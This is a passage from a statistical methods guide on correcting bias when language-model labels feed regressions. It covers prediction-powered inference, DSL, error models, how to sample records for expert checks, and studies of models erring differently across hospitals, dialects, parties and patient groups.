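| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 | 67% | 94% |
| Figurative language | 64% | 5.5 | 41% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 | 0% | 95% |
| Hate speech | 36% | 9.8 | 17% | 94% |

The intervals should cover the true value 95% of the time. For misinformation, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true share, although the model classified more than three quarters of the texts correctly. With DSL, the bias was at most 0.2 points on the nine tasks in the main article. On the bills, only DSL and the expert labels alone achieved proper coverage. Both models are very old, and newer ones would start with less bias on most of these tasks. The result for DSL should also hold for newer models, because its validity doesn't depend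 on how good the model is.

A simpler alternative is to train the same kind of predictor on the checked records and use its predictions as the outcome, without the correction term. In the bills test, its estimates were closer to the truth on average than DSL's, but they were biased and their confidence intervals were too narrow. Egami and colleagues accept that it may suit researchers who care more about small errors than about valid intervals.

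The 2023 version of DSL corrects only outcomes. The R package dsl, which Fang and colleagues include in their guide, can also correct covariates. Like the other methods here, DSL treats the expert's label as the truth. "When the reference labels are uncertain" discusses this assumption.

### Using the model's probabilities

Researchers usually store only the model's chosen answer. Two papers from late 2026 look at whether keeping its probabilities gives better corrected estimates.

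Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to assign a probability to every category in three tasks: identifying opinion in news sentences, hate speech in online comments, and the type of event in protest reports. They ran each regression once with the full probabilities and once with only the most likely category, and repeated this 2,000 times with a different set of checked records each time.

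After correction, the probabilities gave more accurate estimates than plain labels for all nine combinations of model and dataset. They reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with PPI at a fixed weight of 1, and by 0.6% to 4% with DSL. The gain from DSL is probably smaller because DSL already uses the expert labels to estimate how reliable each answer is. Without correction, the probabilities did better in only five of the nine cases. On the news sentences, Qwen's probabilities gave much worse estimates than its plain labels, so researchers still need to check records when they use probabilities.

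The probabilities help because they separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Five people judged each news sentence. When a model called a sentence factual or opinion, they tended to agree with it more often if it had given a higher probability. This was not true of sentences it called mixed. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event that happened, the correction has to make up only 0.4, rather than the full 1 it would have to make up for a wrong yes-or-no label.

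*Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) introduces a similar method for ratings, called DiPPI. A model's predicted ratings for two wines might both average 88, even if its probabilities are concentrated near 88 for one wine and widely spread for the other. DiPPI uses the checked records to learn how to predict the expert's rating from all of these probabilities. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.4 nano on 10,000 wine reviews, to estimate how ratings rise with price, and on 4,386 online requests rated for politeness. DiPPI's intervals had close to 95% coverage and were narrower than those from versions of PPI that use only the average or most likely rating.

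Zhang and colleagues also prove that using the spread of probabilities does not help if it adds no information about the expert's rating beyond the average and the covariates. A yes-or-no label is one such case, because a single probability describes the whole spread. For most extracted variables, then, storing one extra number per record is enough, and it takes little space.

### Modelling the errors

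TeBlunthuis and colleagues take a different approach and describe the errors with a statistical model. Their method works for an outcome or a covariate. For a covariate, such as infection severity in the antibiotic study, it combines three parts:

- The main model is the regression of interest, which predicts a rash from severity and the drug.
- The exposure model gives the probability that an infection is severe for patients on each drug.
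- The error model gives the probability that the LLM records "severe", depending on the true severity and, if necessary, on the drug and the rash.

For a checked patient, the researcher knows the true severity and can use it directly. For an unchecked patient, the method considers both possibilities and weights each by how probable it is:

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}} P(Y_i \mid x, Z_i)\; P(W_i \mid x, Y_i, Z_i)\; P(x \mid Z_i).$$

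Here $x$ is the unknown true severity, $W_i$ is the LLM's label, $Y_i$ is whether the patient had a rash and $Z_i$ is the drug. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the coefficients that make the whole dataset, checked and unchecked, most probable. When the LLM labelled the outcome instead of the severity, the main model already gives the probability of each true value, so the exposure model isn't needed.

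The method makes efficient use of the expert labels, but only if the error model is right. Suppose an LLM records an infection as severe more often when the note mentions a rash, and the researcher leaves the rash out of the error model. The estimate will then be biased, and labelling more records with the LLM won't fix it. PPI and DSL don't have this weakness. Such error patterns can be easy to overlook. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from a Google sister company, was 92% accurate but too often flagged comments as toxic when the writer disclosed their race or ethnicity. An error model for its labels would have to include that disclosure. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend testing for such patterns in the checked records before choosing a correction.

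They compared their method with three others in four simulations, using classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate. The classifier labelled either a covariate or the outcome, and its errors were either random or related to another variable in the regression. Each dataset had 1,000 to 10,000 records, and people had labelled 100 to 400 of them. In the simulation where errors in the covariate depended on the outcome, the uncorrected coefficient had the wrong sign.

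Only the method proposed by TeBlunthuis and colleagues was consistent in all four simulations, meaning that its estimates approached the truth as the data grew. In small samples, however, its intervals for a mislabelled outcome were inaccurate. *Multiple imputation*, which fills in the missing true values with repeated random draws, worked for covariates but not for outcomes. A calibration method by Fong and Tyler worked only for a covariate with non-differential error. A fourth method, which needs only published error rates, was biased in every simulation. ("How errors travel when datasets and papers are reused" covers correction from summary statistics.) TeBlunthuis and colleagues designed the main simulations partly to confirm that the methods work where theory predicts, so the results are little evidence of how often researchers will choose the right error model for real data.

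Their first recommendation is to analyse the human labels alone and use a classifier only if the answer is unclear. This saves work but gives the researcher two chances to find a significant result. Choosing the main estimate in advance would avoid this.

### Choosing which records to check

PPI and DSL use the errors in the checked records to estimate the errors in the rest. This is valid because the checked records are chosen at random, even if the causes of the errors are unknown.

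The number of records to check depends on the precision the researcher needs, and hardly at all on the size of the collection. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts check 5% to 10% of the records, but a fixed percentage is a poor rule. Checking 500 of the 10,000 records in group B gives a standard error of 1.12 points. If the group had a million records, the same 500 checks would give a standard error of 1.05 points, but the rule would call for at least 50,000 checks. In a collection of 300 records, 5% is 15, which is far too few to estimate an error rate.

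Simple random samples are inefficient when events are rare. In the earlier example where only 2% of patients had an event, the model would flag 371 of 10,000 patients, including 196 false positives, and miss 25 events. A random sample of 500 would include only about 19 flagged patients. A *stratified* sample divides the records into groups and draws a chosen number from each. If the experts check 140 flagged patients and 360 of the others, the standard error falls to about 0.31 points, compared with 0.49 for PPI with the best weight on a simple random sample.

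Missed events are still hard to find with stratification. The 360 unflagged patients would include about one missed event on average, and nearly 40% of such samples would include none. A researcher whose sample included none would conclude that the model misses nothing and report an interval that is much too narrow. Researchers can address this by checking more unflagged records, or by using an easily searched clue, such as a keyword, to define a stratum where missed events are more likely.

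*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used DSL with a stratified sample to study race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges after software has removed details that could reveal a suspect's race. An LLM judged whether names, physical descriptions and similar details appeared in 4,879 documents before and after redaction. The team aimed to have a person check 80 of the 2,081 short documents and 20 of the 2,798 long ones. Because the team selected each document independently, the actual numbers were 78 and 25, but DSL requires only the selection probabilities, which the team knew.

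Each checked short document in that sample stands for 26 documents, and each long one for 140. If the LLM's label is the prediction, one error in a checked long document moves the estimated share of all documents by almost 3 percentage points. Checking short documents at a higher rate saves the reviewer time, but it can make the estimate less stable. Checking a smaller share of a stratum makes sense if its records take more work to check or the model rarely gets them wrong.

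Medical researchers often use *two-phase sampling*, in which they collect easily obtained data on everyone and then use those data to decide whose charts to review. They can also review charts in waves, using the results of each wave to choose the next charts. Lotspeich, Tahir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overcoming Data Challenges to Measure Whole-Person Health in Electronic Health Records*. They had ordinary hospital records on 1,000 patients and could review the charts of only 100. They wanted to know whether patients with more measurements in an unhealthy range, such as high blood pressure or cholesterol, were more likely to need a hospital or emergency visit.

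The team chose the first 52 patients in equal numbers from four strata, defined by whether the patient had a visit and whether the recorded health score was good or bad. They then used the error rates from these charts to simulate several ways of choosing the remaining 48. The best was *residual sampling*, which picks the patients whose outcomes the uncorrected regression predicts worst. These were patients who had a visit despite a low predicted risk, and patients who had no visit despite a high predicted risk.

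Residual sampling works with likelihood methods, which use a model of the errors to account for the unchecked records. It doesn't work with design-based supervised learning (DSL), because a patient whose outcome the regression predicted well has no chance of selection. A researcher who plans to use DSL can still check surprising records more often, but has to give every record some probability of selection and record that probability.

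In the uncorrected data, each additional unhealthy measurement raised the odds of a visit by 10%. That estimate rose to 21% after reviewers checked the first 52 charts, then fell to 12% after they had checked all 100. The intervals for the two corrected estimates, 17% to 25% and 9% to 15%, don't overlap even though the final analysis included all the earlier charts, so they are probably too narrow. Reviewers found few errors in the recorded values, but many values were missing, and the charts supplied information for only 21% of those. In Lotspeich and colleagues' simulations, the corrected estimate was biased when the charts filled in half of the missing values or fewer, but it was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one.

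### When the checked records are a convenience sample

A correction can fail if the model's errors in the expert-labeled records differ from its errors in the rest of the dataset. Researchers are often tempted to use whatever expert labels they have, which might come from an older project, from records that were easy to read, or from cases where two models disagreed. Suppose the experts in group B check only long, detailed notes, where the model catches 95% of events, compared with 80% across the group, and patients with long notes have the same risk as the others. The model's average error in those notes is +0.6 points, so the correction lowers group B's estimated risk from 17.6% to 17.0%. Group A's risk is correctly estimated at 20%, so the corrected results still show a false gap of 3 points.

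A researcher can also spoil a random sample by using it to improve the prompt. If someone tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the sample, the model will probably have a higher error rate on the other records, and the correction will be too small. Egami and colleagues leave the effect of such choices to future work. The safe option is to tune the prompt on one set of expert-labelled records and correct the estimate with another.

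Sometimes researchers cannot validate a random sample. Only an autopsy can confirm Alzheimer's disease, for instance, and researchers cannot choose at random who will have one. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,669 older people in Washington State, of whom 837 had died and had an autopsy. Doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's in 38% of the autopsied people but in only 19% of the whole group. Measured against the autopsy results, the diagnoses had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 76%.

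Shen and colleagues simulated similar data in which an exposure raised the risk of disease by 7 percentage points. When people were chosen for checking at random, every correction method they tried was unbiased. When sicker people were more likely to be checked, methods that ignored this were off by more than 2 percentage points, or about 30% of the true effect. The bias disappeared when the researchers estimated each person's chance of being checked and gave more weight to checked people whose chance was low.

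In the real data, this adjustment made little difference. With or without it, the corrected estimates of how much high blood pressure raises the risk of Alzheimer's ranged from 3 to 8 percentage points, while the uncorrected estimate was much closer to zero. Misdiagnosis seems to have mattered more here than who had an autopsy. But the adjustment works only if researchers have measured everything that affects both selection for autopsy and the disease, and Shen and colleagues point out that researchers can't check this from the data alone.

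## Whether model labels add anything to human labels

A researcher who has expert labels for a correction could instead analyse only the expert-labelled records. The resulting estimate is unbiased if those records are a random sample, so the model's labels are worth adding only if they make it more precise. Two large tests reached opposite conclusions about whether they do.

### The two tests

Ludwig and colleagues found that adding the model's labels to 250 human labels always lowered the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true value. In their simulation with samples of 5,000 Congressional bills, they compared the corrected estimate, which uses both kinds of label, with an estimate from the 250 human-labelled bills alone. They treated the regression on the human labels for all 10,000 bills as the true value, and drew 1,000 samples for each combination of topic,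 comparison, model and prompt. The corrected estimate's 95% intervals were slightly too narrow. They contained the true value about 93% of the time with 250 human labels and 90% with 125. The corrected estimate was no longer more accurate by the time 1,250 of the 5,000 bills had human labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels on their social-science tasks, and their advice is close to the opposite. People labelled texts chosen at random, by the model's low stated confidence, or by a predicted chance of error. The researchers then analysed the human labels alone, combined them with the model's labels for the remaining texts, or applied a correction. The corrections were DSL and *confidence-driven inference* (CDI), a method related to PPI for samples that favour texts the model probably mislabelled. For the methods that used a model's labels,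 they also compared three ways of choosing the model.

The uncorrected mixtures gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time, as expected, since replacing 1,000 labels out of 10,000 removes only about a tenth of the bias. CDI lowered the rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it considerably, but the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than the mixtures did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to the fewest missed or reversed effects for any given rate of false positives, although the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%.

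### Significance and squared error

The 60-point figure compares correction with uncorrected mixtures, which miss few effects because their confidence intervals are narrow. Groups A and B from the earlier sections show why this comparison is misleading. Each group has 10,000 records, of which experts check 500. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level gives the wrong result when both groups have a true risk of 20%, and when group A's risk is 25% instead.

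| | Finds a gap when there is none | Misses a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | over 99% | under 1% |
| Expert labels only | 5% | 53% |
| PPI with $\lambda = 1$ | 5% | 6% |

The uncorrected labels always show a gap, even when none exists, so they never miss a real one. PPI has slightly less power than the uncorrected labels but much more than the expert labels alone.

Baumann and colleagues count an effect as real if it is significant in the full set of human labels. This definition puts any small sample at a disadvantage, even when every label is correct. If a difference is only just significant with 10,000 human labels, a random 1,000 of those labels would show a significant difference less than 10% of the time. The corrections must have missed some effects for this reason.

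A different weakness of squared error is that it can favour a biased estimate. Wang and Li also compared their estimates with those from human labels alone. The table gives the typical error of their regression coefficients in percentage points, with the range across their three models. All these results use the models' chosen categories, not their probabilities.

| | Hate speech (300 of 2,974 comments checked) | Protest type (450 of 4,271 reports checked) |
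|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model labels, uncorrected | 3.26–5.51 | 3.41–3.98 |
| PPI with $\lambda = 1$ | 5.67–6.25 | 5.21–5.40 |
| DSL | 4.81–4.86 | 4.26–4.40 |

On the protest reports, estimates from the uncorrected labels were closest to the truth with every model. But the models had labelled the whole collection, so all the remaining error is bias, which an ordinary confidence interval leaves out. A researcher might still choose the uncorrected labels to get the smallest typical error, but they would not give a valid significance test.

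The choice of measure is only part of the explanation. An unbiased estimate with a smaller error and an accurate confidence interval should miss fewer effects than human labels alone at any given rate of false positives. In Baumann and colleagues' test with 1,000 labels, the corrected estimates missed more effects, so on many of the tasks they were probably less precise than estimates from human labels alone, or their confidence intervals were inaccurate.

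### How much a model can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule for planning a study. If a study needs $n$ expert labels without a model, then with a well-tuned PPI estimate and a very large number of unchecked records it needs about

$$n\,(1 - R^2).$$

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the model's labels and the reference labels, or the share of the variance in the reference labels that the model explains. A model that explains half of the variance halves the number of expert labels. For a yes-or-no label,

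$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,(Se + Sp - 1)^2}{p^*(1-p^*)},$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $p^*$ is the rate that the model records.

The next table applies these formulas to a study that would need 1,000 expert labels without a model. The strong model has a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.98, and the weak one has 0.70 for both. The last column shows the results when the researcher fixes the weight $\lambda$ at 1 instead of tuning it.

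| | Accuracy | $R^2$ | Labels needed, tuned | Labels needed, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 20% have the event | 95.9% | 0.76 | 243 | 256 |
| Strong model, 2% have the event | 97.8% | 0.40 | 599 | 1,113 |
| Weak model, 20% have the event | 70.0% | 0.11 | 891 | 1,673 |

The strong model saves about three quarters of the expert's work when the event is common. When the event is rare, its accuracy is higher but it saves much less work, because more than half of the events it records are false positives. The weak model saves about a tenth of the work. Without tuning, the weak model is worse than no model, and so is the strong model when the event is rare.

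Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. One of their studies compared how common two types of pancreas cell are, and would have needed 785 expert labels without a model. A weak model that used only each cell's donor ($R^2$ of 0.14) reduced this to 740, and a strong one that used the activity of 20 genes ($R^2$ of 0.98) reduced it to 306. The simple rule would give about 675 and 16. The savings were smaller because the plan allowed for only 500 unchecked cells, and an average over 500 model labels is itself uncertain.

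In another of their studies, only 1.8% of skin images showed melanoma. The best model was reasonably good at ranking images by risk, but its $R^2$ was below 0.05, and it only reduced the number of human labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296.

The rule needs an estimate of $R^2$ before the main study, which usually means having experts label a pilot sample. When researchers compare groups, they need an $R^2$ for each group. The formulas are also too optimistic for studies with fewer than about 20 expert labels.

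### Why correction did poorly in the larger test

Several features of Baumann and colleagues' test made the models' labels less useful than they were for Ludwig and colleagues.

**The share of records checked.** Even with the best weight, a model reduces the variance of an estimate only by $R^2$ times the share of records left unchecked. That share was 95% in Ludwig and colleagues' main test. The dataset sizes listed by Baumann and colleagues show that 22 of their 37 tasks were large enough for the test with 1,000 human labels. In 8 of those 22, the human labels covered at least a quarter of the texts. In the smallest, with 1,599 news articles, a model with an $R^2$ of 0.5 could reduce the variance by only 19%. Ludwig and colleagues also found no advantage once people had labelled a quarter of the bills, so the two studies agree on this point. Baumann and colleagues add that labels from a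 strong model can reduce the risk when a researcher has very few human labels.

How much model labels add depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Policy topics are fairly easy to label. One of Baumann and colleagues' tasks uses 10,000 texts from Egami and colleagues, which are almost certainly Congressional bills. Without correction, GPT-4o led to the wrong conclusion on only 7% of the hypotheses for that task, compared with 31% on average. On the hardest tasks, the models' average F1 scores were around 0.2, and labels that poor have little to add. Some of the tests also picked a model at random from a set that included very small ones. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts reduced the overall risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

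As with melanoma, a model can save little work on a rare category. Each of the five topics in Ludwig and colleagues' data covers 13% to 28% of the bills, so a sample of 250 bills contains at least about 30 on each topic. Baumann and colleagues split every task into yes-or-no questions, one for each category, and one of their tasks has 48 categories. The average category in that task covers about 2% of the texts, so 100 human labels would include about two examples of it.

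Two examples are also too few to train the predictor inside DSL. When DSL failed, Baumann and colleagues' program tried other settings until one produced an estimate. They also used logistic regression, which has no finite estimate if all the human labels in one group are the same. When this happened with CDI, the program used the human labels alone. Ludwig and colleagues used linear regression, which doesn't have this problem. Baumann and colleagues' workarounds are sensible for keeping a large experiment running, but a researcher with so few examples should probably collect more labels before trying any correction.

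Lack of tuning can't be the main explanation, because it was Ludwig and colleagues who didn't tune. Their plain subtraction worked because the labels were good and the topics common, but it can fail otherwise. In Wang and Li's results on hate speech and protests, PPI with a fixed weight of 1 did worse than human labels alone with all three models, while DSL did better with the same labels. DSL's advantage was equivalent to having very roughly 15% more human labels for hate speech and 35% to 40% more for protests. DSL also beat human labels alone with every model on the news sentences, where people had judged only 100. It can therefore work well with small samples and recent models.

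Ludwig and colleagues checked a simple random sample. In Baumann and colleagues' main comparison, CDI used a sample that favoured texts with likely errors, while the human-only estimate used a random one, so the comparison changed both the sample and the estimator. The predicted errors relied on the models' stated confidence, which was a poor guide to their accuracy. The difference in sampling probably matters less than the other differences, because Baumann and colleagues found that how they chose the texts made little difference for any given use of the labels.

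I find the two sets of results compatible, but neither study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each feature contributed.

### Dividing the checks between questions

Many studies have several extracted variables and one budget for expert labels. The model may need a lot of checking on one variable and almost none on another. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, work out how to divide the budget. For each question $q$, they define a difficulty $A_q$, the variance that remains in the human answers after making the best use of the model's predictions. If the difficulties are known, the number of human labels for each question should be proportional to

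$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}},$$

where $w_q$ is the importance of the question and $c_q$ is the cost of one label.

The test used a survey of more than 2,000 people. An LLM received each person's profile and predicted their answers to 68 questions. The questions' difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so if all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the hardest should get about three times as many human answers as the easiest. The best weight on the LLM's predictions ranged from 0 to 0.72, which means that for some questions the predictions did not help.

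Researchers don't know these difficulties in advance, so Ye and colleagues propose a method that estimates them as the human answers come in. It assigns each new label to the question where it might reduce the total error most for its cost. It also gives extra weight to questions whose difficulty is still uncertain, so that an early underestimate doesn't leave a hard question with too few labels.

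The savings on the real survey were small. When both used the LLM's predictions, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human labels. It needed up to 6.9% fewer than an equal split that used only human answers. In simulated data with larger differences between questions, it needed up to 22.7% fewer than an equal split. Predicting a person's answer from their profile is harder than reading a fact from a document, so LLMs may save more work in data extraction. An equal split is a reasonable default when the variables are similar, but a researcher who extracts both a patient's sex and the severity of their infection should devote most of the checks to severity.

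### An experiment to settle the disagreement

A decisive test would run both groups' methods on the same human-labelled datasets, including the bills and the harder tasks, with current models. It would compare human labels alone, plain subtraction, PPI with a tuned weight, and DSL, using the same random sample of human labels for each. The researchers would vary, one at a time, the number of human labels, the share of records checked and how common the category is. They would also report every case where a method failed to produce an estimate, instead of substituting another method's estimate.

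The experiment also needs effects of known size, so that the truth doesn't depend on a significance test. Researchers can create them by resampling texts within each group until the human labels give both groups the same share of positives, or shares that differ by, say, 5 points. The model's sensitivity and specificity within each group stay the same. This is better than shuffling the group labels, which would also create comparisons with no true difference but would make the model's error rates equal across groups and so remove the most harmful kind of error.

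For every method, the researchers would report the squared error, the coverage, and the share of true gaps it missed at a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. If Chen and colleagues' rule is right, tuned PPI should miss fewer gaps than human labels alone when the model explains a good share of the variance and most records are unchecked, and the two should perform about equally otherwise. If human labels alone still miss fewer gaps when categories are common and models are accurate, Baumann and colleagues' advice to rely on human labels would hold well beyond the conditions they tested.

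## When errors differ between groups

Few researchers check whether a model makes more mistakes in one group than in another, so nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies in which language models graded medical text, and only one study tested for bias by race, gender or socioeconomic status. Indirect evidence suggests that unequal errors are common. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o produced false positives 26% of the time, but the figure would have been near 5% if errors had been equally common in each group. Studies that look for unequal errors directly have found some large differences between hospitals, treatments, political parties and dialects. The evidence on patients' race and sex is more mixed.

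### Hospitals that write differently

Percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) opens a narrowed heart artery, usually with a balloon or a stent. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (Bhatt, Warner and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to identify complex procedures from reports at three hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. A procedure could be complex because, for example, doctors placed three or more stents.

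| Hospital | Complex procedures, expert reading | Model's accuracy | Complex procedures, model's labels (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgeport | 21.5% | 75.6% | 45% |
| Lawrence and Memorial | 22.2% | 77.7% | 43% |
| Yale New Haven | 21.6% | 88.2% | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the model caught 97.7% of the complex cases at each hospital, which was its overall sensitivity. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the hospitals, but specificity did. A researcher who used these labels would conclude that Bridgeport does far more complex work than Yale New Haven, when the true rates are almost identical.

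The hospitals' reports differ in style and length, with a median of 495 words at Lawrence and Memorial and 863 at Yale New Haven, but it isn't clear which difference caused the errors. On the easier question of whether a report described a PCI at all, Yale New Haven had the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, at 95.5%, compared with 97.1% at Bridgeport and 100% at Lawrence and Memorial. High accuracy on one variable therefore doesn't show that the model works well on a hospital's notes in general. A newer model with a better prompt would probably make fewer of these mistakes, since Bhatt and colleagues tuned theirs on only a few notes.

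A better model can't help when the information it needs is missing from the record. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, describes a study of models that predict asthma in children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the others, and the models' error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest. Humphries, Anand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence* that notes about complex patients can also contain stigmatising language and subjective judgements, which a model may then turn into data.

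### A treatment that looks like the outcome

The clearest example of differential error comes from English cancer records and involves no language model. All the women in the AZURE trial received standard treatment for breast cancer, and about half also received zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, through a drip for five years. *Identification of recurrences in women diagnosed with early invasive breast cancer* (Probert, Dodwell and colleagues, 2025) developed fixed rules to find recurrences in routine hospital data and compared the results with the trial's own follow-up of 1,930 women. The hospital data did not distinguish zoledronic acid from chemotherapy, so the rules sometimes treated the drug as a sign that the cancer had returned.

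| Distant recurrence (cancer that has spread) | Control | Zoledronic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the rules | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Specificity of the rules | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Five-year risk, trial follow-up | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Five-year risk, routine data | 19.9% | 26.7% |

A drug that made little difference appears to raise the risk of recurrence by nearly 7 percentage points. Probert and colleagues had already noticed the problem in a sample of 150 women and added rules to prevent it, but the rules only partly worked. More than five years into the trial, after drug treatment had ended, specificity was about 98% in both groups.

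Overall sensitivity was 95.6% and specificity was 91.9%, which would not have worried most readers. An LLM could make the same mistake if a note says only that a patient "attended for infusion". Any study that compares treatments is at risk when a treatment produces records that look like records of the outcome.

### What the model expects

Information about a text's author can also influence the label a model assigns. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, which an earlier experiment had used to study human coders. Four GPT and Llama models classified each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration, first without a party name and then with each of four party names.

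Adding the Greens' name to a statement made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label it positive, while adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 15.9 points less likely to do so. The same set of statements would therefore be labelled positive about 30 points more often under the Greens' name than under the Freedom Party's. Even the centre-left Social Democrats' name added 6.7 points, whereas human coders had reacted only to the two parties at the extremes. The human coders also reacted less strongly. In regressions that adjust for differences between the statements, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for the human coders and 46 points for the models.

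Using the party name isn't always a mistake. The promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy" in one of the statements could mean almost anything, and knowing the party helps a reader guess what it means. But a researcher comparing the parties would then be partly measuring the model's existing assumptions about them. Asirvatham and colleagues found no such reliance on the party name in their invented Labour speeches, which were much clearer than many real manifesto statements.

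Prestige can have a similar effect in business research. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that prestige cues shifted labels by 12 to 13 percentage points, and changes to the context shifted them by 69 to 85. The prestige cues may still bias a comparison between companies more, because a famous investor's name appears in only some companies' documents. Context that a researcher supplies with every document can greatly change the overall level, but it biases a comparison only if it affects one group's documents more than the other's.

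*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the first experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in 211 short biographies and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. The effects were mostly small. The models were 6 percentage points less likely to call people with typically Black names self-disciplined than people with typically White names, and 1.2 points more likely to call them aggressive. They were 7.6 points more likely to consider people with Arab names hireable. Törnberg suggests this may be because developers have trained models to avoid discrimination in hiring. Of 2,964 tests, 116 were statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

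Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts, each in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, with the same content in both versions. The table gives the average difference for the African American version, in percentage points.

| Label | Difference | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
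| Written by an educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The study has no reference labels, so whether these differences are errors depends on what each label means. Someone could argue that a "professional tone" means standard English, but the differences in anger and toxicity are much harder to defend because the two versions have the same meaning. Törnberg's texts contain many features of the dialect by design, and real posts with fewer of them might produce smaller gaps. But even a gap of a few points would matter in a study that compares the toxicity of two online communities.

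People have this bias too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. Reference labels may therefore contain the same bias as the model's labels, and a correction would leave it in place. ("When the reference labels are uncertain" covers this problem.)

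**Changed answers.** Some studies count how often a model changes its answer when someone adds a demographic detail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added six demographic descriptions to medical exam questions, and 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. This figure is hard to interpret because models can change their answers for almost any reason. GPT-4o, for example, changed answers even when it read the same plant descriptions twice. *Instability Floors* (2026) recommends measures that track the direction of each change. Only the net change biases a comparison of averages, so if a demographic detail turns as many 1s into 0s as 0s into 1s, the group's average stays the same.

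### Avoiding or overusing sensitive labels

Models may apply an unpleasant label too rarely or too often. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on tweets that people had already labelled.

| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that contain hate speech | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Tweets against abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

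All three models underestimated opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and labelled too many tweets neutral. Kotte tried three other prompts, but none fixed the problem. Asking Mistral to reason before answering raised its estimate to 53.9%, while reminding it about safety and fairness lowered the estimate to 37.1%. All three models have only about 7 billion parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to how the best current models behave.

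A model can estimate the overall rate of hate speech exactly and still be badly wrong about every group in the data. Zephyr's overall estimate was exact only by coincidence. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancel out only when about 43% of tweets are hateful. Suppose a researcher used Zephyr to compare a forum where 20% of posts are hateful with one where 60% are. With the same error rates in both, Zephyr would label 33% and 51% of posts as hateful, so the measured gap would be 18 points instead of 40.

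The models' opposite errors also create a risk for long projects. If a researcher labelled one year's tweets with Zephyr and the next year's with Mistral, hate speech would appear to rise from 43% to 75% of tweets even if the true rate had not changed. This is differential error by year, and it can happen whenever a company replaces the model behind a service. The simplest protection is to relabel the whole collection with one model.

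### Race and sex in medical records

Most available comparisons by race and sex test models built for medical text, which are smaller than today's chatbots. The results are mixed.

*Toward structuring real-world data* describes a system that read cancer records almost equally well for most groups, but it identified the tumour site correctly for 48.3% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, compared with 69.6% of white patients. Fewer than 2% of the words that most influenced the model could reveal ethnicity, so stereotyping probably wasn't the cause.

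However, they counted performance as equal if the worse group's score was at least 80% of the better group's, a lenient standard known as the "80% rule". Sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.80 would pass, yet that difference produced the false 3-point gap between groups A and B in the earlier example. The rule comes from work on discrimination, and a research comparison needs a much stricter standard.

*Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* reports that the model did better for Hispanic patients (F1 score 0.82) than for non-Hispanic patients (0.64). The researchers compared nine characteristics, so there was a sizeable chance that at least one would show a significant difference by luck. The score for Black patients was a perfect 1.00, presumably because the test included very few of them.

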